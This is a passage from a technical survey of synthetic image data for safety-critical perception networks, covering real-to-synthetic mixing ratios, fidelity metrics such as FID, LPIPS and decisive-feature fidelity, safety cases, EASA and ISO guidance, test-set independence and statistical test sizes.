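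The best ratio thus depends on whether synthetic images replace real ones or are added to them, on how many real images there are, and on how closely the synthetic ones match the task. The earlier theory of weighting two sources also predicts this. The best ratio depends, too, on how the program draws images during training, which a reported figure such as "1% real data" doesn't show. With 100 real and 9,900 synthetic images, only about one in seven random batches of 16 contains a real image. If the program instead fills half of every batch with real images, it draws each real image 99 times as often as each synthetic one.

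A developer therefore has to try several ratios for each task, with repeated runs and equal training time, and compare them on real validation images kept separate from the final test. Even methods that train without real images need some for this comparison. The table sorts the methods by the real data that training itself requires.

| Real data needed for training | Method | What it changes | Main way it fails |
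|---|---|---|---|
| None | Colour, blur and contrast alterations | Finished synthetic images | Some classes get worse; too many alterations hide objects |
| None, if the camera's properties are known | Lens and sensor simulation | Finished synthetic images | The simulated effects do not match the camera |
| None | Domain randomization | The virtual scene | The varied feature determines the label, or few images resemble service |
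| Images without labels | Image translation | The style of synthetic images | The translator adds or removes objects |
| Images without labels | Feature matching | The backbone's features | It matches conditions that should stay distinct |
| Images without labels | Self-training | The labels used in later training | The network reinforces its own errors |
| Images with labels | Mixed training | The composition of the training set | The ratio suits a different task or dataset |
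| Images with labels | Pretraining and fine-tuning | The order of training | The network forgets conditions missing from the real images |

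## Measuring whether a synthetic image can stand in for a real one

The most direct way to judge synthetic training images is to train a network on them and test it on real ones. Every change to the generator requires a training run and labelled real images, so developers would like a score they can compute before training. The score should measure fidelity, which is how well a synthetic example stands in for a real one for a stated purpose.

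Some scores compare only the synthetic and real images, so they are the same for every network. Others run a particular network on the images and compare its responses. Whether a synthetic image can stand in for a real one also depends on its purpose. A network trained on synthetic images has to learn something that holds for real ones, while synthetic test images have to make a trained network fail where it would fail in reality.

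### Scores computed from the images alone

The most common score is the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). A program runs both sets of images through Inception, a network trained on ImageNet, and records the features that the network computes for each image. It summarises each set by the mean μ of these features and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. With r for real images and s for synthetic ones,

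FID = ‖μ_r − μ_s‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_s − 2(Σ_r Σ_s)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. A lower value means more similar sets. With a single feature, FID would be the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real images had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the synthetic ones 6 and 1, FID would be 1 + 1 = 2.

FID uses only the mean and covariance of the features. Suppose the only feature is brightness, and half the real images are night scenes with a value of 0 and half are day scenes with a value of 10. The mean and standard deviation are then both 5. A synthetic set of mostly dusk scenes could have the same mean and standard deviation, and therefore an FID of 0.

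The number of images also affects the score. *FLORA* (2025), which computed FID from only 500 generated images, gives the variance of the estimate as roughly A/n_r + B/n_g, where n_r and n_g are the numbers of real and generated images and A and B are constants. If one set is small, enlarging the other therefore does little to reduce the variance. Small sets also bias FID upwards. The kernel Inception distance (KID), which *When Digital Twins Meet Large Language Models* (2025) uses alongside FID to judge driving simulations, avoids this bias.

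Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares two individual images by running both through a trained network and averaging the squared differences between their features at each position in several layers. The weights in this average are fitted to people's judgements of which images look alike. Because LPIPS averages over the whole image, erasing a distant pedestrian barely changes the score.

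A set of images can look realistic while each image still differs from its real counterpart. *Cam2Sim* (2026) rebuilds a recorded driving scene in the CARLA simulator. Redrawing the simulator's images with Gaussian splatting cut FID, which compares whole sets of images, by 85%, from 245.9 to 37.7, over 3,144 viewpoints. LPIPS, which compares each image with the real frame from the same viewpoint, fell by only 36%, from 0.757 to 0.488.

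Developers can also use a discriminator, the classifier that replaced the divergence term in the theoretical bound, and treat its mistakes as a sign that the synthetic images are realistic. However, the discriminator may rely on differences between real and synthetic images that the perception network ignores.

### How well these scores predict performance

In *Metric-Guided Synthetic Image Data Rendering for Deep Learning compatible with Agentic AI* (2026), LPIPS and FID were among the three measures that best tracked perceived realism across three renderings of the same scene. But an image that looks real is not necessarily useful for training.

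Hagn found that a training set with a lower FID gave a worse mIoU on real street scenes than one with a higher FID. *Diffusion-Based Tumor Inpainting for Renal Segmentation under Clinical Data Scarcity* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for generators that draw tumours into CT scans. Two of the generators had similar FIDs, but one was much less useful for training. The generator with the worst FID was about as useful as the more useful of those two.

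People's judgements can also mislead. In *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance* (2026), a study of satellite and aerial images, people rated one dataset more realistic than another (3.42 against 3.09 out of 5), but the higher-rated dataset had a lower segmentation score (58.3 against 66.2).

Such failures occur partly because FID responds only weakly to what the images contain. In *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data*, Nam, Yeo and Kim (2026) ranked 20 sets of aerial video frames by their similarity to a reference set. One set came from the same footage as the reference but was narrowed to a single dominant class, sequence or range of object sizes. Its average rank by FID was 6.5, ahead of 12.5 for varied sets from another source. The test assumes that the narrowed set is the worse training data, which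 is plausible for most uses.

The same study also has the best evidence for FID. For both COCO and a drone dataset, Nam and colleagues generated 18 training sets from the same layouts, varying only the generator's settings, and trained a detector from scratch on each. They also added one or two sets of real images to the comparison. Ranking the sets by FID gave nearly the same order as ranking them by detector score, with rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.89, where 1 means identical order.

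That result is less impressive than it sounds because one setting determined most of the sets' order. The COCO sets fall into three groups of six according to how strictly the generator followed its prompt, and the groups' detection scores do not overlap. A score that only separated these groups from each other and from the real images, and ordered the sets within each group at random, would have an average correlation of about 0.92.

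Nam and colleagues' own score reached 0.98 and 0.96. It groups images by the number and size of their objects, compares features only within each group, and adds a penalty if the groups' proportions differ between the two sets. Computing it takes about 13 minutes per set, compared with 1.3 hours to train a detector. The version that worked best on COCO did not work best on the drone images, so a developer with a new dataset would not know in advance which to use.

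The link is weaker across different kinds of data. In *Auditing Metrics for Synthetic Data Utility*, Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026) compared 12 measures on 21 dataset variants from seven families, including metal parts, aircraft seen from above, crops and driving. LPIPS was the best single measure. Its correlation with performance was 0.585, which accounts for about a third of the variation. The seven families use different performance scores, so part of that correlation may come from differences between tasks. Within families, the correlation was 0.351, which accounts for about an eighth of the variation.

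Bartkowiak and colleagues also combined a measure of appearance with a measure of geometry, which counts the points a program can match between a real and a synthetic image. This raised the correlation to 0.834 on the data used to fit the combination. When they fitted it on some families and tested it on the others, the correlation was negative in 19% of the splits, meaning datasets with better scores tended to perform worse.

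Two studies of the same 2,126 driving images from KITTI seem to contradict each other. In *Data Quality Matters*, Steinhauser, Reis and colleagues (2025) compared each photograph with compressed copies and with its rendered counterparts in Virtual KITTI. The larger the LPIPS distance, the less a network's output on the compressed or rendered image agreed with its output on the photograph, with correlations of −0.74 for detection and −0.87 for segmentation. FID correlated almost as strongly with agreement. Safaei and colleagues compared the photographs only with their rendered counterparts in Virtual KITTI 2 and found almost no link between LPIPS and output agreement, with rank correlations of −0.02, 0.21 and −0.10 for three networks.

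The results are compatible because the first study pooled the renderings with images whose compression ranged from mild to extreme. LPIPS distinguishes badly damaged images from nearly intact ones, and badly damaged images cause more errors. But a developer who has already chosen a renderer needs to predict which of its frames a network will respond to as it does to the real ones, and LPIPS was of little use for that.

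### Why the same average accuracy is not enough

Hagn's alternative to FID compares the performance of two networks, one trained on synthetic images and the other on real ones. Both label the same real test images, and the measure is the Wasserstein distance between the histograms of their mIoU per image. Six networks trained on the same real data from different random starting weights had nearly identical histograms, so the shape depends more on the training data than on chance. Using this distance to tune a simulated lens and sensor raised mIoU on real street scenes by about 7%. The method needs labels for the real test images.

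A histogram does not record which image got which score, and finding failures requires that information. Suppose a network looks for a pedestrian in each of 100 real scenes and misses the pedestrians in scenes 1 to 10. Two generators each make a synthetic copy of all 100 scenes.

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes missed in the real images | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Scenes missed in the synthetic images | 1–10 | 11–20 |
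| Accuracy on real images | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy on synthetic images | 90% | 90% |
| Real failures found by synthetic testing | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| False alarms | 0 | 10 |

Accuracy is the same on synthetic and real images for both generators. With generator A, a developer who examines the synthetic failures learns what goes wrong on the road, such as failing to detect people in dark clothes. With generator B, the developer spends time on ten problems that don't occur in reality and misses all ten real ones. Examining ten scenes picked at random would be better, since on average one of them would be a real failure.

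Real generators fall somewhere between A and B. To find out where, the developer has to compare results scene by scene, which requires a synthetic image to match each real one.

Steinhauser's group considers an altered image a valid test image only if the network makes the same mistakes on it as on the original photograph, such as mistaking a bush for a car. None of the alterations in the study met this standard, not even mild compression, so a practical test needs to tolerate some differences.

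### Safety-aware fidelity

Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, set out which differences a developer can tolerate. They start from a scenario description, a list of what the scene contains, such as a car close ahead, another far away, and rain. A synthetic image made from this description is faithful if at least one real image that fits the same description is close enough to it. They define closeness in four ways:

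- Input fidelity compares the pixels or general appearance.
- Latent-feature fidelity compares the values inside the network.
- Output fidelity compares the network's answers.
- Safety-aware fidelity compares only those parts of the answers that affect safety.

A small change to an image can alter a network's output, so a synthetic image with pixels similar to a real one's may still produce a different output. Safety-aware fidelity is less strict than output fidelity because it allows differences that don't affect safety. If the network detects a distant car only in the synthetic image, the image is still faithful as long as the car poses no danger. If it detects a nearby car in only one of the images, the synthetic image fails. A synthetic image can also be faithful when the network misses the nearby car in both, because the synthetic test then reveals a real danger.

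Cheng and colleagues chose 90 varied photographs from KITTI and made three synthetic versions of each. They made one by restyling the photograph to resemble images from the CARLA simulator. They made the other two with ControlNet, a method for steering a diffusion model, using the photograph's edges for one and its estimated depths for the other. They treated every object above a certain size in the image as relevant to safety, which they admit is a crude substitute for a proper safety analysis. Then they counted the relevant objects that a detector found in a photograph but not in its synthetic version, or the reverse.

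The generators were tuned by trying 125 combinations of contrast, brightness and sharpness. The table gives the number of disagreements for the best and worst combinations.

| Detector | CARLA style | ControlNet, edges | ControlNet, depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 105–123 | 216–231 | 230–240 |
| Faster R-CNN | 215–244 | 475–512 | 592–610 |
| SSD300 | 105–130 | 107–117 | 240–256 |

The choice of generator usually mattered much more than the tuning. For Faster R-CNN, the best depth-based images produced 592 disagreements, while the worst CARLA-style images produced 244. The counts for CARLA-style images, including the untuned ones, varied by 29, so tuning lowered the count by at most that much.

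The best generator settings differed between detectors. A developer who replaces the detector would therefore have to tune the generator again. Even for a single detector, the settings that gave the best safety-aware fidelity often differed from the settings that gave the best output fidelity. Cheng and colleagues chose the settings and counted the disagreements on the same 90 pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain carries over to new scenes.

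### Decisive-feature fidelity

A network can produce the same output from a real and a synthetic image for different reasons. It might steer left in the real scene because of a pedestrian and in the synthetic one because of a road sign. The agreement would then be a coincidence and could disappear if the scene changed slightly.

Safaei and colleagues developed decisive-feature fidelity to detect this. It works as follows:

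1. For the real image, a program searches for the smallest area that it would have to repaint to change the network's output.
2. It repeats the search from several random starting points and averages the results into a map of 16 by 16 cells.
3. It does the same for the synthetic image, independently.
4. The mean squared difference between the two maps is the decisive-feature distance. The pair passes if this distance is below a threshold.

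The researchers split the 2,126 pairs from KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2 into 1,701 for tuning and 425 for testing. They examined three fixed networks, which predict steering angle, drivable area and lane lines.

Output agreement was a poor guide to decisive features. The rank correlation between the two was −0.21 for steering, −0.09 for the drivable area and 0.13 for lane lines. In one pair, tuning the image for output agreement alone reduced the mismatch in the drivable area by 74% but increased the decisive-feature distance by 16%. Tuning for decisive features as well gave the same output match and limited the increase to 7%.

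Tuning for appearance, output and decisive features together gave these changes over all the test pairs. Output agreement ranges from 0 to 1, and the last column gives the distance below which 90% of the tuning pairs fell.

| Network | Output agreement | Decisive-feature distance | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | +0.178 | −0.064 | 0.064 |
| Drivable area | +0.208 | −0.025 | 0.570 |
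| Lane lines | +0.319 | −0.008 | 0.582 |

The decisive-feature distance improved substantially only for steering. For lane lines, tuning for output alone did slightly better.

The threshold is set from the distances between real and synthetic images in the tuning set so that 90% of those pairs pass. Passing therefore means only that a pair is no worse than usual for this renderer. Safaei and colleagues also mention using distances between matched real images, which would be more informative because it would show how much the map varies when both images are real.

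The maps also record only where the decisive area is, not what it shows, so they could match even if a sign stood exactly where the pedestrian had been. The search is slow and partly random, and another explanation method might find different areas. The experiments don't test whether a better decisive-feature score helps a developer find more real failures, which is the main reason for wanting one.

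### The need for matched pairs

Scene-by-scene measures need a real and a synthetic image of the same scene, and small mismatches can distort the result. If the virtual camera is slightly to one side, the decisive area moves in the image and the distance increases even if the network relies on the same object. Cheng and colleagues avoided this by making the synthetic images from the photographs. When they instead had ChatGPT describe each photograph and DALL-E 3 draw a new image from the description, they could not precisely control the number and position of the cars, so they had to compare the overall rate of missed nearby cars, which cannot distinguish generator A from generator B.

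Developers most want synthetic images of scenes that are too rare or dangerous to record, so they have no real images to compare them with. They then have to assume that fidelity measured on ordinary scenes carries over to these, and a safety case would have to defend that assumption. Safaei and colleagues recommend their measure mainly for copies of recorded scenes. For scenes with added hazards or changed weather, they suggest checking only whether the network's decisive features stay stable as the scene changes.

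### Estimating how much real data a training set needs

Paxton, Akagić and colleagues (2026), in *Data Safety*, tried to use measured differences to decide how many real images a synthetic training set needs. They worked with CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photographs, each only 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. One synthetic version, CIFAKE, came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and they made another with EDM, a newer diffusion method. They trained three networks on each and tested them on real photographs. The EDM images worked nearly as well as real ones, but the CIFAKE images did much worse.

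Two measurements helped explain the difference. CIFAKE classes that were farther from their real counterparts in the features of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, tended to have lower accuracy. Frogs were among the farthest, and one network trained on CIFAKE scored only 0.12 out of 1 on them. The second measurement was the entropy of brightness, which is high when an image uses many brightness levels about equally often. Differences in entropy between real and synthetic classes had a correlation of up to 0.87 with the loss in accuracy. But each correlation was calculated from only ten classes, so a value of 0.87 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.53 to 0.97.

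Paxton and colleagues then replaced CIFAKE images with real ones in steps of 10%. With 30 to 40% real images, the networks did about as well as with real images alone. They found this range by training at each ratio, and the paper gives no formula for predicting it from the measured differences. Like the construction-site experiment, this one lacks a control trained only on the real images in each mixture. With 50,000 training images, 30 to 40% would be 15,000 to 20,000 photographs, which might have been enough by themselves.

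Adding real data afterwards worked less well. The researchers fine-tuned networks trained on CIFAKE on 10% of the real images. The network that had scored 0.12 on frogs reached 0.67 after ten passes through the data and levelled off at 0.74, compared with 0.86 after training on real images only.

When real images replaced the synthetic ones for frogs only, a ResNet-50's recall on real frogs rose by 0.92, but its precision fell by 0.52 because it also labeled many other animals as frogs. The network had probably learned to label any image that looks like a photograph as a frog, because only the frogs in its training data were photographs. The same could happen in a driving dataset if a developer adds synthetic examples of only one rare class, because the network could then identify that class by whatever distinguishes synthetic images from real ones.

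That warning applies to vehicles better than the figure of 30 to 40% does. A CIFAR image has 1,024 pixels and one main object, which the network only has to name. A driving image of 1,024 by 576 pixels has 576 times as many pixels and contains objects of many sizes, which the network also has to locate. Sky, shadows and exposure largely determine the brightness entropy of a whole street scene, so it would reveal little about a pedestrian who fills a few hundred pixels. Paxton and colleagues call for separate checks in specialised fields where safety matters. A vehicle developer could still repeat the procedure, adding the comparison missing here and reporting results separately for each class.

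## Synthetic data in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer writes it, and an assessor looks for gaps in it. If the developer synthesized some of the data, the assessor must be able to check where each image came from and what results on the synthetic images imply about performance with the real camera.

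### The argument for a driverless train

In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) worked through part of a safety case for the driverless regional train studied in the German research project safe.trAIn. They chose one component, a segmentation network that labels each pixel of the camera image as track or not track. Real images of accidents are scarce, so developers may have to synthesize them. The researchers count simulated images, altered recordings and the output of generative models as synthetic data.

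Their method starts from a list of "AI safety concerns", which are weaknesses of machine learning that could make a system unsafe. A team of safety, AI and railway experts splits each concern into goals and gives each goal a "verifiable requirement" that the system either meets or fails. For the concern "problems with synthetic data", the researchers set two goals:

- The network performs about equally well, on average, on real and synthetic images.
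- The network perceives real and synthetic images in about the same way.

The requirement for the first goal compares mIoU scores:

|mIoU on real images − mIoU on synthetic images| ≤ ε₁

The second goal is there because the first comparison depends heavily on which images the two test sets contain. To check it, a program records how strongly the neurons in chosen layers respond to each image. These responses are called neural activation patterns. The requirement is

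Δ(activations on real images, activations on synthetic images) ≤ ε₂

where Δ is a measure of the distance between two distributions.

The paper gives no numbers for ε₁ or ε₂ and reports no measurements from the track detector. Schnitzer and colleagues leave the thresholds to the expert team because no single value suits every system. They explicitly don't claim that these metrics are sufficient. The case study shows how to structure the argument but isn't evidence that any detector would pass.

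### What the two goals leave open

An average can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the track pixels in every synthetic image and marks no other pixels as track, so its IoU for track is 0.90. On 1,000 real images, it does the same in 990 and misses the track completely in ten. If every image has the same number of track pixels, the IoU on real images is 0.891. The mIoU, which also averages in the easy background class, falls by only about half a point. The detector would pass a test that allows a one-point drop in mIoU, even though it misses the track completely in 1% of real images.

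Two scores can also be similar because both are poor. Schnitzer and colleagues address this under a separate concern, lack of robustness, by setting a minimum score for each difficult condition in the operational design domain (ODD), such as bad weather or dust on the lens. But they make the test images for those conditions by altering real ones, so the result again depends on whether the altered images are realistic.

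Different proportions of easy and hard images can also hide a gap between synthetic and real performance. Suppose a detector scores 0.95 in clear weather and 0.80 in rain on synthetic images, and 0.05 less in each condition on real ones. If half the synthetic images and a sixth of the real ones show rain, the average score over all images is 0.875 on both sets. Schnitzer and colleagues warn about this and require the two sets to have similar proportions of weather conditions and objects.

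Activation patterns might reveal a difference that the scores miss, such as neurons that respond to the smoothness of rendered gravel. But they can't show that the network is right, because a network that never learned to recognise snow-covered rails may respond to them as it does to open ground in both real and rendered images. A few unusual images also barely change a distribution over thousands, so the scene-by-scene fidelity measures described earlier are better at finding them where matched pairs exist.

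Both goals matter much more for test images than for training images. A network trained with domain randomization might do well on real track even if its training images meet neither goal, and real test images can show this directly. Meeting the goals also requires real images of the relevant conditions, and there are hardly any of collisions.

### Synthetic data in the lists of safety concerns

Schnitzer's team built on a list from Bosch, published in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020). It names nine concerns about neural networks in driving and ten ways to mitigate them. Synthetic data has no entry of its own but comes up under testing, where the researchers write that reliable results on synthetic data require proof that the data is valid with respect to real data. They call this "highly non-trivial".

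*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) expanded the list to fourteen concerns. It split one broad concern from 2020, that the data may not match the real world, into four: limits on how fully anyone can specify the ODD, poor coverage of the ODD, bias in the data, and domain mismatch. The paper explicitly includes under domain mismatch synthetic data and augmentation that do not represent the conditions of use.

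The train's two goals mainly address domain mismatch, but synthesized data can raise several other concerns on the list.

| Concern | How synthesized data can raise it | What an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Limited specification of the ODD | A renderer draws only what someone has put into it | Real recordings from varied places and days |
| Poor coverage | Whole conditions or object types are missing | Separate counts of real and synthesized images for each condition |
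| Bias in the data | One class appears mostly in synthesized images, or always in the same place | Scores on real images for each class and position |
| Domain mismatch | Rendered or altered images differ from the camera's | Results on independent real images |
| Leakage between training and test data | Altered copies of one recording end up on both sides | The recorded origin of every image |
| Poor labels | The program and the human labellers follow different rules | One written labelling rule, and checks on a sample |

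The ODD can't be specified completely, which is a good reason to keep collecting real images even when the renderer is excellent. Abrecht and colleagues suggest collecting data in varied real conditions rather than on a test track or from a generator, so that it also includes details nobody specified.

### Tracing every example to its source

In its concept paper, EASA asks developers to trace the finished datasets unambiguously back to the source data, including intermediate versions. Every operation on the data should be reproducible. For an augmented image, the record would need to identify the original recording and list the alterations in order, with their settings and the random seed. For a rendered image, it would need to include the scene description, the 3D models, the camera settings, and the versions of the renderer and labelling program.

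For a generated image, the developer would record the model version, the prompt or layout, the seed and any filtering decision. The same seed can produce a slightly different image on different hardware, so storing the image as well is safer.

Developers can use this record to repair the dataset. If they discover that one airport's runway coordinates are wrong, they can find every image made from those coordinates, including altered copies, then correct the labels and retrain. The record also lets an assessor pick an image at random and have the developers make it again.

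A generative model's own origin is the photographs it learned from. When data comes from outside, EASA lets developers treat a later stage as the origin if they explain how the source was managed up to that point. It is unclear how a developer could give that explanation for a downloaded image generator whose makers don't disclose their training data.

Labels also need a documented rule because, as Schnitzer and colleagues note, one person might mark only the metal rails and another the whole track. A rendering program has to follow the same rule as the people who label the real test images. To measure the effect of label errors, the researchers propose training the same network design twice, once with accurate labels and once with deliberately degraded ones, and comparing the results on accurately labelled test images. Rendered images suit this experiment well because the developer can shift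 every label by an exact amount, such as three pixels.

### Mapping the data to the ODD

A developer can look for gaps by dividing the ODD into cells and counting the examples in each, a method EASA mentions, but the number of cells quickly becomes unwieldy. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a landing aircraft, and dividing each into five ranges gives 5⁶, or 15,625 cells. Adding three kinds of light and four of weather gives 187,500 cells, more than the roughly 110,000 images in *LARD 2.0*. The developer therefore has to decide which combinations matter and defend the choice.

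EASA expects that assessing whether a dataset is complete and representative will take several methods and much expert judgement. *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a research report for EASA by the MLEAP Consortium (Airbus Protect and two partners), supports this. The consortium tried out assessment methods on images and other data, and found none that was sufficient on its own. Most had been designed for other purposes, and their results needed rigorous expert analysis.

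Where data is missing, EASA allows developers to add augmented images or synthetic data from sources such as digital twins and virtual sensors. Counting real and synthesized images separately shows where they have done so. A cell with 500 rendered images and no real ones has enough images for training, but there is no evidence of how the network performs there in reality.

EASA also allows, as an exception, a few ranges in the ODD to be wider than those in the larger system's operational domain if this improves the network's performance. Developers can use this exception to justify some extra variation in training, for example in brightness, but probably not the unrealistic variation used in domain randomization, such as purple grass.

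### Keeping the test data independent

For safety-related applications, EASA requires that the test set share no data point with the training and validation sets. Read literally, this would allow a photograph in the training set and its mirror image in the test set, because the two files differ. The network would then be tested on practically the same scene it was trained on.

Such overlap is almost certain if the developer augments the data before splitting it. Suppose there are 1,000 recorded images with four altered copies each, and a program puts a random fifth of the 5,000 into the test set. For any test image, the chance that the other four versions are all in the test set too is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so about 99.84% of test images have at least one near-copy in the training set.

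Developers should therefore split the original recordings into training and test sets first, and keep everything derived from a recording in the same set as that recording. Consecutive video frames should also stay in the same set, and Willers and colleagues suggest recording test data on different days and in different places from the training data. In Cityscapes, each city appears in only one part of the dataset, as Abrecht and colleagues mention.

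Synthesized data creates less obvious overlaps between training and test data. Developers must not render training images from a scene rebuilt from test recordings, or use test photographs to adapt an image generator. Using the same 3D models for training and test images similarly makes the test easier.

Repeated testing also weakens the test set's independence. Each time the developers see a test score and change the network in response, they fit it a little more closely to that set. Abrecht and colleagues describe a hold-out set that the developers never receive. Someone else could run the final test and report only the result.

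EASA says the test set should "ideally" consist of real data, complemented by synthetic data where appropriate, for example at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope. It makes an exception for surrogate models, which are networks that imitate another model. Their test data can come entirely from a high-fidelity model. The MLEAP Consortium gives the example of a network meant to reproduce the lookup tables of a collision-avoidance system for drones. Testing that network against the tables makes sense because the tables define the correct answers. The same reasoning does not apply to a runway or track detector, because a renderer doesn't define what a real camera will record.

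### How many real images a test needs

If a network fails on a share p of real images, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, the developer needs enough images that a network with p = 0.001 would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 images without a failure are therefore enough, the same number as for the label checks described earlier. A plan that allows one failure needs about 4,740 images, and a plan that allows two needs about 6,300. The developer has to set the plan before testing, because adding images after each failure until the result looks good would make the stated confidence false.

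A network's true failure rate has to be well below the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of passing. At 1 in 3,000, the network would get through the 3,000 images without a failure only about 37% of the time. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%.

The calculation assumes independent images drawn in the proportions found in service. Suppose the 3,000 images come from 30 landing approaches with 100 images each. If failures within an approach have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of images is

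3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 59

and a test without failures supports only a rate below about 5%. A test without failures also gives no way to measure that correlation. Counting each approach as one trial is more cautious and gives a limit of about 10%.

If 5% of the 3,000 images contain fog, passing all 150 shows only that the failure rate in fog is below about 2%.

A rate of 1 in 1,000 per image may also be far too high for the whole system. With a camera that takes ten images a second, it would mean a failure every 100 seconds on average. Many of these failures may be harmless, because software that tracks objects over time can make up for a missed detection in a single image. Willers and colleagues therefore recommend looking at errors over several consecutive images and counting only objects that matter for safety. For example, a car moving at 30 km/h does not need to detect a pedestrian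 500 metres away. If the safety case defines a failure as losing a relevant object for half a second, each independent encounter with such an object is one trial. Synthetic tests are attractive because it would take about three million encounters to show a failure rate below one in a million.

EASA asks developers for quantified limits on how much worse a network may perform in service than in development. It acknowledges that limits based on a network's complexity are often too loose for large networks and says that testing can provide others. The calculation above gives a simple limit of this kind.

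### When synthetic tests could replace real ones

Suppose a developer draws scenes from the operating space and makes a synthetic version of each. Let r be the failure rate on the real scenes and s the rate on the synthetic versions. Let q be the share of scenes in which the network fails on the real version but passes the synthetic one. Every real failure either occurs in the synthetic version too or counts towards q, so

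r ≤ s + q

With a million synthetic tests, the developer could show that s is very small. But to show that r is below 1 in 1,000, the developer must also show that q is below 1 in 1,000. Demonstrating that directly takes about 3,000 matched real images with none of the cases that q counts, and the developer could have used those images to test the network directly.

Fewer real images might be enough if the developer can show that synthetic tests reproduce most real failures. Let k be the share they reproduce. Then r is at most s/k. If the developer collects 14 independent real failures and the synthetic versions reproduce all of them, k is above 80% with 95% confidence, because 0.8¹⁴ is about 4%. After that, some 3,750 synthetic tests without a failure would support a real failure rate below 1 in 1,000. (The overall confidence is then at least 90%, since either of the two 95% statements could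 be wrong.)

If the network fails once in 1,000 images, finding 14 failures at random would take about 14,000 real images. The developer would have to look for failures in difficult conditions or use an earlier, weaker network, and then prove that k is just as high for ordinary failures of the final network. The developer can't easily assume this, because Cheng and colleagues found that the best generator settings changed with the detector. Applying k to conditions with no real images raises the same problem as carrying over fidelity scores.

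Synthetic tests can find faults even without proof that their results carry over to the real world. If a detector misses a rendered person on the track, engineers can investigate the cause and perhaps stage the scene with a dummy. A pass is much weaker evidence, because it supports a claim about the failure rate only if the test would have exposed a real failure.

### Monitoring and limits in service

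Test results apply only to images like those in the test, so EASA expects the requirements for a learned component to include monitoring the operational design domain (ODD) and the component's performance, and detecting inputs from outside the expected distribution.

The network's own confidence is a poor way to detect unfamiliar inputs. Willers and colleagues cite evidence that common networks can give arbitrarily high confidence to inputs far from their training data. A separate monitor can compare each image with examples of familiar conditions, but synthesized examples may make it unreliable. A monitor trained only on rendered images may flag every real image as unfamiliar because of sensor noise. One trained on heavily randomized images may accept real conditions that nobody has tested. Developers should therefore set and check the monitor's alarm threshold with real images.

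Even a good monitor can raise too many alarms. Suppose 1 image in 10,000 shows unfamiliar conditions, and the monitor recognises 95% of those but also rejects 1% of ordinary images. It will raise roughly 100 false alarms for every correct one. Waiting for several alarms in a row helps but slows the reaction.

Conditions also change after approval. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many older datasets, so a detector would probably classify their riders as pedestrians. Recordings of such cases can go into the next training set, but the retrained network needs to be tested again as a new network.

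The developer can exclude a condition from the learned component's ODD when the evidence for it is weak. EASA allows the component a narrower ODD than the system around it, for example with stricter weather limits. A runway detector whose only fog images are rendered could be restricted to good visibility until there are enough real images of fog. The pilot or another system then has to take over in time when visibility falls below the limit.

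### Rules and standards

The documents below differ in legal force. None of them is itself a binding law on synthesized data.

| Document | Field | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Aviation | Guidance from March 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Aviation | Draft, open for comment until 12 August 2026 |
| NPA 2025-07 | Aviation | Draft specifications, open for comment until 10 March 2026 |
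| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Aviation | Industry standard, still in preparation in March 2024 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Voluntary specification, published in 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, including cars | Voluntary standard, first published in 2020 |

EASA describes Issue 02 as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive or detailed guidance. EASA may still refer to it in individual certification projects, so it can affect developers. Its chapter on data management permits synthesized data but sets no maximum share, no measure of fidelity and no threshold for accepting a renderer.

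The concept paper leaves some of this detail to ARP6983 / ED-324, which committees of two industry standards bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, are writing together. EASA (2026) has proposed Issue 03 of the paper, which adds advanced automation, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI to the scope.

ISO 21448, an existing standard for cars, covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but its abilities fall short. According to Abrecht and colleagues, it requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable and to keep monitoring vehicles in the field. ISO/PAS 8800 specifically covers AI in road vehicles, and the same researchers say their safety concerns helped inspire it. ISO can publish a PAS, or publicly available specification, before a full standard exists, and *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) still lists ISO/PAS 8800 as an emerging standard.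 Under UL 4600, developers must provide a safety case but can largely choose their own methods.

NPA 2025-07, a "notice of proposed amendment", is the first step towards formal aviation rules on AI. EASA presents it as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal's public summary describes a general framework for trustworthy AI and doesn't mention synthesized data. Adopting the proposal would not by itself create binding law, because EASA issues detailed specifications, while the EU's lawmakers make binding regulations.

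According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), an aviation news report, a second proposal was due in 2026 to add the framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In late July 2026, NPA 2025-07 was still the only AI proposal among the first 50 entries on EASA's consultation list. EASA keeps a separate list of proposals on which it consults only selected parties.
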